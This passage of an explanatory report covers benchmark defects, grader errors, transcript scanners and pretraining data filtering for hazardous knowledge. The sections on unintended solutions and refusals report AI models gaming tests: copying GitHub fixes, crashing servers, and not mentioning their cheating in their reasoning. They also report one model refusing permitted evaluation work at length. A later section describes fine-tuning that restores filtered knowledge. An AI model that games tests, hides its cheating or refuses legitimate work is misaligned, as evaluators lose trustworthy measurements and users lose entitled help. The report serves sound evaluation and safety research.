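| OpenAI, engineers | 249 (34%) | Tasks judged broken |
| Aggarwal and Hu | 258 (35%) | Tasks with overly strict tests |
| Dan and colleagues | 480 (66%) | Tasks repaired or removed for any reason |

The 66% figure is not a rate of wrong grades. In 223 tasks, the only specific change was to grading files, often to stop the grader running irrelevant tests that might crash or time out. Another 15 repairs improved the wording without fixing a defect.

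Dan and colleagues classified each task by its main problem. The last column below gives the likely error if someone used the benchmark to judge a dangerous capability.

| Main problem | Tasks | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| The grading software or environment could decide the result | 247 | False reassurance |
| Tests required something the instructions did not state | 141 | False reassurance |
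| Instructions contradicted the tests | 15 | False reassurance |
| Tests left part of the work unchecked | 34 | False alarm |
| Instructions gave away the solution or test details | 22 | False alarm |
| Other | 21 | Unclear |

By this count, 403 problems could hide ability and 56 could exaggerate it. The ratio for actual grades may differ, because many of the grading problems affected only occasional attempts.

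Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks on the revised benchmark. Newer models and the removal of bad tasks explain some of the rise from 80.3%, but the repairs clearly mattered too. Of 27 tasks with corrected instructions, 18 had not been solved by any system the researchers tried on the old version. All the frontier systems now solve 15 of those 18.

### Wrong reference answers

Questions with a single reference answer avoid some of the problems of software tests, but that answer can be wrong. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions in fields from mathematics to the humanities. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check every question, with help from language models that tried to answer it. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and could not settle the remaining 689, often because the question depended on unstated assumptions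 or needed expertise they lacked.

Some revisions corrected only the worked solution, which does not affect a model's score. In all five fields the researchers analysed, most of the faulty reference answers were wrong rather than incomplete, vague or badly formatted. The share that were wrong was highest in biology and medicine, at 97%.

The corrections changed models' scores considerably:

| Model | All questions, before and after | Questions with a corrected question or answer, before and after |
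|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4%, 48.2% | 19.0%, 48.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4%, 43.3% | 14.4%, 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9%, 36.4% | 7.9%, 47.5% |

Correcting the questions raised both models' scores and brought DeepSeek-V3.2 from far behind Gemini 3 Pro to almost level with it, so the original errors had exaggerated the difference between them. Gemini 3 Pro may have memorised more of the faulty answers, or it may have been better at guessing what badly worded questions meant.

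The gains may be somewhat overstated. Experts made the final decisions, but language models helped find and repair the errors, so the new answers could lean towards answers that models tend to give.

Even specialists who write their own questions make mistakes that a strong model does not. *TheoPhysEval* (Ramesh Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day without AI. GPT-6 Astra, with web search and other tools, solved 49 of them.

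GPT-6 Astra's score was initially lower because the evaluators marked several more of its answers wrong. They then consulted the physicists who had contributed those problems, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. Each corrected solution matched GPT-6 Astra's answer. The only remaining failure was a problem that no model solved, and its intended solution relied partly on a loose reading of the question.

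This kind of recheck starts with the model's apparent failures, so it would miss a wrong reference answer that the model had matched. Most of the answers were numbers that a model was unlikely to match by chance. But some of the physicists had used AI tools to solve their problems, so a reference answer and a model's answer could contain the same mistake.

After the final runs, the researchers also found that two questions had not fully specified which conventions to use. They changed the grading to accept the conventions the models had chosen.

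Wrong reference answers in a test of dangerous knowledge usually make a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is. An evaluator who trusted the original TheoPhysEval solutions would have underestimated GPT-6 Astra. A wrong reference answer can also cause a false alarm in a test of good behaviour, because it penalises the right response.

### When graders disagree

Different graders can also reach different verdicts on the same attempt. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran AI agents through 2,160 customer-service conversations in τ²-bench, a later version of τ-bench, and scored each one in four ways:

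- Native scoring, the benchmark's own method, compared the final database with a reference version and checked for required actions.
- A language model acting as judge read the conversation and the record of tool calls.
- The same judge also read the company's policy document.
- A simple program, the boundary check, compared whether the task called for a change to the database with whether the agent had made one.

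When the judge without the policy graded a conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with native scoring on only 56.2% of conversations. It passed about 96% of all conversations, while native scoring passed about 53%.

To find out which was closer to the truth, two people labelled 120 conversations without seeing any automatic verdict. Im used their labels to estimate error rates for the full set. The table covers whether the agent handled the customer's request correctly.

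| Grader | Passed, but people judged it a failure | Failed, but people judged it a success |
|---|---|---|
| Native scoring | 7.0% of all conversations | 11.2% |
| Judge | 39.9% | 1.8% |
| Judge with policy | 37.8% | 0.0% |
| Boundary check | 21.6% | 1.9% |

People judged about 43% of conversations to be failures, so the judge without the policy passed roughly 92% of all failures (0.399/0.432). In the measurement model, *a* is 0.92 and *b* is 0.03. Their sum is 0.95, close to the value of 1 at which a grader cannot distinguish good agents from bad ones. Two agents with true success rates of 50% and 70% would have observed rates less than one percentage point apart.

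The labelled conversations included 11 in which the agent made a change that the policy forbade, such as cancelling a booking that did not qualify. The judge passed all 11, with or without the policy document. A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed six of them without the document. With it, the stronger judge caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that people considered correct in every respect.

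The boundary check caught all 11 forbidden changes without using a language model. It was much worse at catching other errors because it could not tell whether a permitted change was correct. It missed 29 of the 53 conversations in which people found fault with the agent's decision to change the database or leave it alone.

Incomplete records can also cause a grader to make mistakes. In the same study, Im tested a safeguard in which a model reviewed database changes before the agent made them. In one conversation, the reviewing model repeatedly rejected a legitimate change because its input did not show that the order was still pending. The software had shortened each tool result to 800 characters, and the order's status began at character 950.

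The exact figures may be unreliable. There were only eleven forbidden changes, and the two labellers were Im and a colleague. The main judge, GPT-4.1 mini, was a small, older model, and it may have favoured the agents it graded because they came from its own model family. Policy compliance was hard to judge even for people. After the labellers met to agree on their criteria, their kappa on that question was only 0.31, and no automatic grader did better than calling every conversation compliant.

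### Unintended solutions

An agent can also pass a test in a way its designers did not intend. In 2025, Hamin and Edelman of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported searching the center's past transcripts for such cases. Some models had found answers online during the test, and others had satisfied the grader without doing the intended work. Minimum estimates of how often this happened ranged from 0.1% to 4.8% of transcripts, depending on the benchmark and the type of behaviour. The highest figure came from a hacking test in which models had crashed a server instead of exploiting the specified vulnerability.

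NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, counts a pass as cheating if it undermines the measurement, even if the model broke no explicit rule. This definition is sensible for judging data because an evaluator can apply it without knowing what the model understood.

The problem can be far more common when the answers are easy to find. While revising SWE-bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that one frontier model had copied official fixes from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked access to the site, the model still solved 237 of those tasks. Copying had inflated its score by as many as 114 tasks, or about 16 percentage points. But counting every copied solution as a failure would have underestimated the model, because it could solve two-thirds of those tasks without copying.

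Unintended solutions make a model look better at the intended task than it is, which would normally cause a false alarm in a dangerous-capability test. But CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* warns that tighter rules may make a test understate a model's ability if they forbid legitimate methods. For instance, real attackers can search the internet, so a hacking test without internet access may underestimate what a model could help them do. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline but allows limited internet access in its hacking tests.

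How to interpret a transcript also depends on which danger the evaluator wants to measure. Under CAISI's revised instructions, a model that crashes the server without using the specified vulnerability fails the task. But the same transcript would be evidence of a dangerous capability for a regulator worried about attacks that knock services offline.

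## How are defects in test runs found, and how reliable are the checks?

Evaluators can look for defects by inspecting the tasks before a test or by reviewing the models' behavior after it. Every kind of check raises some false alarms and misses some defects, so finding none means little without an estimate of the share of defects the check catches.

### Checking tasks before running them

The simplest checks need no AI. A program can confirm that every file mentioned in the instructions exists, that the reference solution passes the tests, and that an empty answer fails them. The last check would have caught the airline tasks that rewarded agents for doing nothing.

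Such a program cannot detect whether the instructions and the tests describe the same task. Tu and colleagues built BenchGuard to find these mismatches. It has a language model check a task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and environment settings against one another. In ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, one task's instructions specified a particular heart recording, but the reference solution read a different file. Another task required a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, but the grading script searched for the drugs' names, so an agent that followed the instructions exactly would fail.

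The benchmark's creators confirmed 12 defects that the audit had found in tasks they and nine subject experts had already reviewed several times. Claude Opus 4.6, working alone, found 10 of the 12. This probably overstates the model's detection rate, because the list excludes any defects the whole audit missed.

BIXBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks, allowed a fairer test of using models to audit tasks, because experts had independently reviewed 50 of its tasks and corrected 24 separate problems. The best single model found 13 of the 24, and five models together found 20. The five audits cost $14.38 in total.

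Together, the models reported 383 findings, 272 of which matched none of the experts' corrections. Tu and colleagues reviewed those 272 in under an hour and picked out 24 likely defects, or five after merging duplicates. In one, the reference solution dropped two samples from the data, which the instructions didn't mention. All five models flagged this and the experts had missed it, perhaps because people who write a solution tend to think their own choices are obvious. But none of the models flagged that a question about a "frequency ratio" was ambiguous.

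### What people miss

Defects can survive careful human review, as they did in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out at a command line. Reviewers spent an average of three hours on each task, and the creators had an agent try to cheat on every one. In a later audit, Claude Opus 4.5 read each task's files, reference solution and tests, and rated the tests' coverage from 1 to 5. It gave 15 tasks a 3 or lower. The person running the audit examined those 15 and found real problems in ten, judged two to be sound, and lacked the expertise to assess the other three.

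The lowest-rated task required the agent to find lost changes in a website's version history and merge them. Finished copies of the files were already in a folder the agent could read, and the tests checked only the files' contents, so an agent could pass by copying the finished files. In another task, the reference solution broke the instructions by accepting some badly formed internet addresses, and the tests included no such addresses.

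A third task referred to stealing a neural network's weights, which triggered OpenAI's content filter and stopped the model from working on the task. A reviewer reading the task could easily miss this problem, because it appears only when someone runs the task with a particular provider's model.

People can also read transcripts, but they seldom read all of them. Hamin and Edelman warn that spot checks can miss infrequent behaviour. If 1% of transcripts contain a defect, someone who reads 20 at random has an 82% chance of seeing no defects. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) suggests also reading transcripts that look unusual. For example, a success after very few steps may indicate a shortcut, and an attempt that ran out of time may indicate a broken tool.

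### Refusals that looked like failures

The UK AI Security Institute found a serious problem in a set of 6,390 transcripts by combining several simple methods. The transcripts came from nine models, which each attempted 71 hacking exercises ten times. In each exercise, the model had to find a hidden string of characters and submit it through a tool. The institute first had people read some of the failed attempts, and they noticed that one model, labelled B4, often refused to do the work.

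Staff then plotted the length of every transcript. About 30% of B4's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and in those, 95% of the model's messages were refusals such as "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually typed the refusals into the submission tool. The test counted each refusal submitted this way as a wrong guess and set no limit on guesses, so the attempt continued. B4 used the tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts, or about 85 times per attempt.

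B4 therefore did not engage with the tasks in at least 30% of its attempts, and it might have solved many more tasks if it had.

Counting messages also showed that two models from a different developer barely used their reasoning mode, although AISI had set it to "high". Their scores may have understated what they could do because of the low reasoning use, which might have looked normal in any single transcript.

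AISI also had GPT-4.1 check messages for particular statements, such as a claim that the task was impossible. Checking messages one at a time worked better than giving it a whole transcript. Each statement cost about £30 to check across 90 failed attempts. At that rate, checking all 6,390 attempts would cost about £2,100 per statement, though probably less because successful attempts were usually shorter. AISI only spot-checked the results, so it could not say how many cases GPT-4.1 had missed.

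### How well do scanners work?

A scanner is an automated check that searches transcripts for defects. The simplest kind looks for fixed phrases, which was enough to confirm B4's refusals because the model kept using the same phrases. When Dubois and colleagues searched another set of hacking transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", they found only a few refusals because models had refused in many ways, some without any obvious keyword. The researchers then switched to a language model.

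CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a scanner that uses three language models. Each model receives the transcript, the original grade, a list of known ways to cheat and information about the intended solution, and rates its confidence in every suspected case from 1 to 10. CAISI reports the cases that average at least 5. Averaging reduces false alarms but can hide a defect that only one model recognised. For example, a case rated 9, 3 and 2 averages 4.7 and is dropped.

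The most detailed test of scanners so far is *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, from July 2026. The researchers built scanners for four types of defect:

- **Access to the answer:** the agent can find the solution without doing the task.
- **Tool failure:** software or a website that the agent needs does not work.
- **Unclear answer format:** the grader accepts "blue" but rejects "light blue", and the instructions do not explain why.
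- **Guessing:** the agent can guess the answer, such as "<0.05" for a p-value in a scientific paper.

The researchers ran each scanner with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They developed the scanners' instructions on one set of transcripts, then tested the scanners on another set, from five benchmarks, without changing the instructions further. Five people helped to label the transcripts for severity from 0 to 3, and the researchers counted a score of 2 or more as a defect.

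Defects were rare, so a random sample would have contained too few to measure how many the scanners missed. The researchers instead aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark. This over-represents flagged transcripts, which can make a scanner look better than it is. To correct for that, they gave each reviewed transcript a weight:

weight = transcripts in the group / transcripts reviewed from the group

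If people review 25 of 200 unflagged transcripts, each one stands for eight, so one missed defect among them counts as eight.

People found 20 real cases of unclear answer format in the transcripts they reviewed, and GPT-5.4 had flagged 14 of them, or 70%. The weighting correction lowered the estimated share of real cases flagged to 25%, because the six cases GPT-5.4 missed came from a large pool of mostly unread transcripts.

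The study reports several measures:

sensitivity = defective transcripts flagged / all defective transcripts

specificity = sound transcripts left unflagged / all sound transcripts

precision = defective transcripts flagged / all transcripts flagged

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

Sensitivity is the same quantity as the efficiency of a LIGO veto. A scanner has a high F1 score only if it catches most defects and most of its flags are correct.

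| Defect | Scanner model | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | GPT-5.4 | 93% | 86% | 0.74 |
| Guessing | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 94% | 0.54 |
| Access to the answer | GPT-5.4 | 70% | 84% | 0.50 |
| Access to the answer | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 95% | 0.50 |
| Unclear answer format | GPT-5.4 | 25% | 97% | 0.30 |
| Unclear answer format | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45% | 89% | 0.37 |
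| Tool failure | GPT-5.4 | 74% | 89% | 0.27 |
| Tool failure | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17% | 92% | 0.14 |

F1 scores ranged from 0.14 (confidence interval 0 to 0.33) to 0.74 (0.59 to 0.86). The results for tool failure are especially uncertain because people found only ten real cases in the 167 transcripts they reviewed for it.

GPT-5.4's tool-failure scanner had a low F1 even though it caught about three-quarters of the tool failures. Suppose 30 of 1,000 transcripts contain a tool failure, which is close to the rate inferred from the study's figures. The scanner would catch 22 of them but also flag about 107 of the 970 sound transcripts, so only one flag in six would be right. It could still be useful, because reading the 129 flagged transcripts instead of all 1,000 would find most of the failures. But using the raw flag rate as the defect rate would badly overstate it, giving 13% instead of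 3%.

### Why the scanners failed

Commands often fail in an agent's ordinary work, so recognising which failures are defects takes some knowledge of the test. CORE-Bench leaves software packages uninstalled because setting up the environment is part of the task. GPT-5.4 often reported the missing packages as a tool failure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually treated them as part of the task, but still missed most of the real failures.

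The scanners also made mistakes on unfamiliar kinds of test. The researchers had developed them without any customer-service conversations, and GPT-5.4 flagged an order number in one such conversation as a leaked answer. On CVE-Bench, where agents are supposed to break into web applications, the scanners flagged almost every transcript for access to forbidden information.

The two models made different mistakes, so combining them helped in some cases. Counting a flag from either model gave 61% sensitivity for unclear answer formats, compared with 25% and 45% for the models alone. Specificity was 87%, slightly lower than for either model alone.

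The human labels are also an imperfect standard, because the people labelling the test transcripts could see the scanners' output, which may have pushed them towards agreeing with it. Dubois and colleagues recommend hiding that output from reviewers and repeating the validation whenever a scanner's underlying model changes. The large differences in the table support the second recommendation.

### How many clean transcripts are enough?

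Whether finding no defects in a batch of transcripts is reassuring depends on the size of the batch and the sensitivity of the check.

Let p be the share of transcripts with a defect and s the sensitivity. The chance that a transcript has a defect and the check catches it is ps, so the chance of finding nothing in that transcript is 1 − ps. If the transcripts are independent, the chance of finding nothing in n of them is:

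(1 − ps)ⁿ

To rule out a defect rate of p or more with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 0.05. Taking logarithms, and remembering that ln(1 − ps) is negative, gives:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ps)

| Sensitivity of the check | Clean transcripts needed to rule out a 5% defect rate | To rule out a 1% defect rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59 | 299 |
| 80% | 74 | 373 |
| 50% | 119 | 598 |
| 17% (Claude Sonnet 4.6 on tool failures) | 351 | 1,761 |

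For low rates, n is roughly 3/(ps), so halving the sensitivity doubles the number of transcripts needed.

The formula applies only if people reread every flagged transcript and dismiss the false flags. A scanner with 89% specificity would wrongly flag about 13 of 119 sound transcripts, so without this review the evaluator would almost never see a clean batch.

The evaluator also needs a good estimate of the sensitivity, s. GPT-5.4's estimated sensitivity to tool failures was 74%, so an evaluator would need 80 clean transcripts to rule out a 5% failure rate. If the sensitivity were 42%, the lower end of the confidence interval, the evaluator would need 142.

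The hardest assumption to defend is that defects occur independently across transcripts. If a batch of 120 transcripts comes from ten attempts at each of 12 tasks, and a broken tool affects every attempt at a task, the batch contains only 12 independent samples. If 5% of all possible tasks are broken, the chance that all 12 are sound is 0.95¹², or 54%, so a clean batch would be weak evidence even if the check were perfect. The scanner study suggests that correlation between tasks could make its sample sizes too cautious, but in this example correlation between attempts at the same task makes them far too small.

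The check's mistakes can also be correlated. A scanner with 50% sensitivity might catch every missing file but no server timeouts. In that case, no number of transcripts the scanner passed would rule out timeouts.

### Agents that audit whole benchmarks

Wang and colleagues ran a system called Auto Benchmark Audit on 168 benchmarks. One agent downloads and organises a benchmark's code and data, and another investigates each task with command-line tools. The second agent can work from the task files alone or also read transcripts of past attempts.

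Working from the files alone, it reported at least one major issue in 25.7% of tasks. The rate was 13.2% in mathematics and 14.1% in coding, but 42.2% in the 22 benchmarks on safety and alignment. Grading accounted for about half of the problems in the safety group, which often uses language models as judges. Rates varied widely between benchmarks. For example, the rate was 3% in SAGE-Eval and 99% in PrefCleanBench.

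Reviewers examined 56 of the reported major issues and judged 73% correct, or 91% counting those that were partly correct. If those proportions held for all the reported major issues, between 19% and 23% of tasks would have a confirmed major issue. But the sample came from 12 prominent benchmarks that developers use to report capabilities, so the auditor may be more or less accurate on safety tests.

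The agent used by Wang and colleagues also misses defects. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2.0 proposed fixes to 22 tasks without seeing the audit. Wang and colleagues identified 21 separate issues among those fixes, after setting aside some routine ones. Their agent had found 14 of the 21 and partly identified three more. On BIXBench, it found 15 of the experts' 24 corrections, while BenchGuard found 13 using the same model.

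The agent's sensitivity appears lower on SWE-bench Pro. Its audit reported major issues in 85 of the 731 tasks, while OpenAI's engineers judged 249 to be broken. Even if all 85 were among the 249, the agent would have caught only about a third. The agent rated another 142 tasks as having minor issues, so some of the gap may reflect different thresholds for how serious a defect had to be.

Transcripts of past attempts make these audits more thorough. On eight benchmarks, reading them increased the share of tasks rated as having a major issue by 8.5 percentage points on average. Only about half of the major issues found with transcripts had also been rated major from the files alone. Some problems, such as a website that has changed, appear only when an agent runs the task, while others, such as a badly worded instruction, may be easier to see in the files.

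### Testing the checks with planted defects

An evaluator can measure a check's sensitivity by planting known defects in copies of a test and counting how many the check finds. LIGO similarly uses artificial signals to see whether its vetoes remove real signals. Planting defects is especially useful when natural ones are rare. Estimating a sensitivity of about 50% to within 10 percentage points takes around 100 natural defects. If 10% of transcripts contain one, people would have to read about 1,000 transcripts to find that many.

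A check that catches every defect in a small test set may still miss others. If it catches all 20 planted defects, for example, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 86% at 95% confidence, because a check with 86% sensitivity would catch all 20 about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

The realism of the planted defects matters more. While developing its scanners, the July 2026 study gave some models the solutions to their tasks, but the transcripts rarely showed clear signs of this. When the study told models to reveal that they had the answer, the scanners flagged almost every case. A test using only those obvious cases would have greatly overstated how well the scanners work. The study used planted defects only for development and left them out of its reported results.

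Sensitivity therefore has two parts:

s = v × c

Here v is the chance that a defect leaves a visible trace in the transcript, and c is the chance that the check catches a visible trace. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of visible traces, but only 20% of leaked answers leave one. Its sensitivity to leaks is then 18%. An evaluator would need 332 clean transcripts to rule out a 5% leak rate, instead of the 66 that would be enough if sensitivity were 90%.

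Comparing scanners with human readers mostly measures c, because the readers also cannot see defects that leave no trace. Planting defects in the tasks can measure both parts, but only for the kinds of defect that someone thought to plant.

### What transcripts cannot show

Some defects do not appear in the transcript because the agent never encounters them. For example, the transcript will not show that an answer file was readable if the agent never lists or opens it. A scanner that sees only the agent's work may miss a wrong reference answer, and transcripts do not normally contain the grading script's code.

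A transcript cannot show whether an agent would have succeeded if a broken tool had worked, and it does not always show whether a model worked out an answer or remembered it from training.

Asking a model about its own behaviour is an unreliable way to find cheating. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models described their own attempts to cheat as wrong less than half the time, and often did not mention the cheating in their written reasoning. AISI used an automated monitor to find these attempts and checked the monitor against examples that people had identified. AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

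Some defects show up only when an evaluator changes the test and runs it again. To find out whether a readable answer file inflates the pass rate, the evaluator can remove the file and see whether the rate falls. To test for memorised answers, the evaluator can change the numbers in a task so that the remembered answer is wrong.

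## How are training data filtered, and does filtering make models safer?

An evaluator who suspects a defect in a test can change the test and run it again. To check suspect training data in the same way, researchers have to train two models from scratch, one with the suspect text and one without it, and compare them. This is expensive, so most public experiments use models far smaller than the leading ones. Many of these experiments test whether a model trained without text about a dangerous subject, such as biological weapons, is unable to help with it.

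### The steps of a filter

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, describe a filter that removes biology related to bioweapons from such a collection. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a plainer account from one of the groups behind the project, gives its size as over 400 million documents. Running even a small language model on all of them would be costly, so the filter begins with cheap checks:

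1. The researchers started from a deduplicated collection, one without repeated copies of the same text. Copies give a text extra weight in training, and a filter that misses one copy will probably miss them all.
2. A program searched every document for about 6,000 terms, which a language model had drawn from 24,453 documents on the target subject. About 92% of documents contained too few of these terms to raise concern and went straight into the training data.
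3. A classifier, in this case a small language model that had learned from 198,184 labelled examples, gave each remaining document a probability of being hazardous.
4. The filter removed documents that scored above a threshold and kept the rest.

The classifier kept a lot of harmless text from being removed. For example, a leaflet telling people to cover their coughs might contain several of the search terms. In the last stage of training, which used about a tenth of the data, the terms flagged 9.4% of documents, and the classifier cleared nearly half of those. For the earlier stage, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the terms flagged. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

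*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. The researchers read a sample of the flagged documents and found that it matched what they had meant to remove.

Reading flagged documents can reveal useful text that the filter removed by mistake. Any hazardous text the filter missed is in the unflagged documents, where it may be too rare for a random spot check to find. Reviewers would probably find more of it by reading documents that scored just below the threshold, but they would still miss hazardous documents that the classifier scored much lower.

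### Choosing the threshold

Suppose a collection of a million documents includes 10,000 hazardous ones. The figures below are invented, but real classifiers show a similar pattern.

| Remove documents scoring above | Hazardous documents kept | Useful documents lost | Useful documents lost per extra hazardous one removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4,000 | 1,980 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 19,800 | 6 |
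| 0.1 | 100 | 148,500 | 143 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 removes six useful documents for each additional hazardous one. Lowering it again to 0.1 removes 143 useful documents for each additional hazardous one. Whether the second change is worthwhile depends on how much a model could learn from the last 900 documents, which is hard to know in advance.

The total also understates the damage, because the lost documents are not a random sample. If 190,000 of the useful documents are about biology and chemistry, and all the losses come from that group, the lowest threshold removes 78% of the useful documents in those fields. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter mainly harmed their models' knowledge of chemistry and biology. They chose a threshold of 0.939, at which no test of harmless abilities showed a significant drop.

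A classifier's accuracy on a labelled test set is a poor guide to how well it will filter training data. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they used a language model to write harmful and harmless ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions, got the best F1 score on these documents, 0.96, and a much smaller model trained on labelled examples got 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole collection, so the researchers tried using it to recheck only what the small model had flagged. A model trained on the data filtered this way had slightly more knowledge of the hazardous subjects than one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents, and they used the small classifier alone.

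### Filtering parts of documents

A useful document can contain a hazardous paragraph, and a filter that works on whole documents must either keep that paragraph or remove the useful text with it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead removed individual tokens, which are words or fragments of words. They point out that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from short phrases scattered through English documents, so a model may also learn from a few hazardous sentences left in its training data.

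The researchers used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving closely related knowledge of biology. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. For models with 521 million parameters, they tried thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When token filtering and document filtering caused the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering consistently preserved more knowledge of biology.

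The effect grew with model size. The largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power after token filtering, and about 1/30 after document filtering. Both kinds of filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in subjects outside biology and medicine.

The models with token filtering still used medical words in their answers, but rarely correctly. One listed cancer and heart disease as possible causes of dry lips. A filtered model may therefore give confident wrong answers about the filtered subject unless its developer also trains it to refuse.

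Rathi and Radford also found that a poor classifier can be an effective filter if the developer lowers its threshold and has enough computing power for pretraining. However, lowering the threshold also removes more useful text.

### How much dangerous knowledge does filtering remove?

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, filtering reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the margin over guessing fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Even the unfiltered model did poorly on these questions, so the experiment is a weak test of how filtering would affect a model that does well on them.

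O'Brien and colleagues trained larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters, until the unfiltered one could answer half of a similar set of biology questions. Their filtered models scored about as well as guessing when the questions did not list possible answers, and somewhat better on multiple-choice versions, perhaps because models learn tricks for that format. The researchers saw no overall loss of knowledge outside biology.

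Filtering also works on models trained on biological sequences instead of text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes removing viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. The models became worse at tasks involving viral proteins, and the larger ones declined most, but they did not become worse on other proteins.

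The largest public case, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is less encouraging. The Chinese company Moonshot introduced the model, which has about 2.8 trillion parameters, in October 2026. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the text and the reinforcement-learning environments (tasks with reward functions) used to develop the model, but kept general coding material. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

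Filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but a model that passes four-fifths of such a test is still good at hacking, and K3.1 Pro outperformed its predecessor. Much of the knowledge needed to repair software is also needed to attack it. Anthropic raises this problem in its account of GRAM, an experimental alternative to filtering, and warns that some dangerous abilities may be impossible to separate cleanly from general knowledge by any method. The biology experiments mostly tested recall of facts, which are easier to filter out of training data than a general skill.

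### Can someone put the knowledge back?

Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights, the files that contain its parameters. Anyone with enough hardware can train such a model further (fine-tune it) on any subject filtered out of its training data. Other developers of open-weight models face the same problem. OpenAI, quoted by Fortune (2025), described filtering out hazardous biosecurity knowledge for its 2025 open-weight model.

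O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology over 10,000 steps. The models' scores improved but stayed well below those of the unfiltered model. By comparison, safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands, but think that good training material may be hard to obtain. The biology dataset they used belongs to a larger project that cost over $200,000 to create.

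Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, got a much less reassuring result. They removed medical documents from the training data of a model with about a billion parameters. After fine-tuning on only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers (about 20 papers at 5,000 tokens each), the model could predict the text of such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

Part of the gap between 100,000 and 300 million tokens probably comes from how the two studies measured recovery. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style and common vocabulary, without learning many of the facts needed to answer exam questions. The studies also used different subjects and model sizes. Neither measure shows how much fine-tuning a model would need to help someone carry out a dangerous project.

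Glarou and Jaggi also tested a way to make the knowledge harder to restore. Once every 50 pretraining steps, they updated the model to make it worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. The table compares this suppression with other methods at the same model size.

| Method | Medical tokens needed to match the unfiltered model | As a share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 0.0005% |
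| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million | 0.0007% |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 0.0011% |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 million | 0.010% |

Unlearning here means disrupting how the model internally processes the subject after pretraining. Suppression worked about 20 times better than filtering alone, with little loss of general performance. The advantage was about three times at 113 million parameters and grew with model size. However, 2.09 million tokens is only about 420 papers.

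Even without fine-tuning, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could answer hazardous biology questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Circuit breaking, a later stage of training that scrambles a model's internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up, largely prevented this. None of the defenses they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the relevant text.

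O'Brien (2026) has since become more pessimistic, writing that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models and that the original paper may have been too rosy. In 2025, O'Brien thought that people who could already find the relevant papers would gain little from a chatbot. By autumn 2026, O'Brien was getting a lot of help from agents running experiments around the clock, despite already knowing how to code. A commenter on O'Brien's posts also objected that a model that reasons well enough could work out the missing knowledge from general chemistry and physics.

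### When bad text is useful

Removing more toxic text, such as insults and hate speech, from training data can make a model harder to correct later. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two 2025 studies, by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, in which researchers filtered out toxic or otherwise harmful text and then trained the models to behave safely. Attackers could sometimes manipulate these models more easily than models trained on the harmful text. One explanation is that a model can't learn to avoid repeating insults unless it can recognise them.

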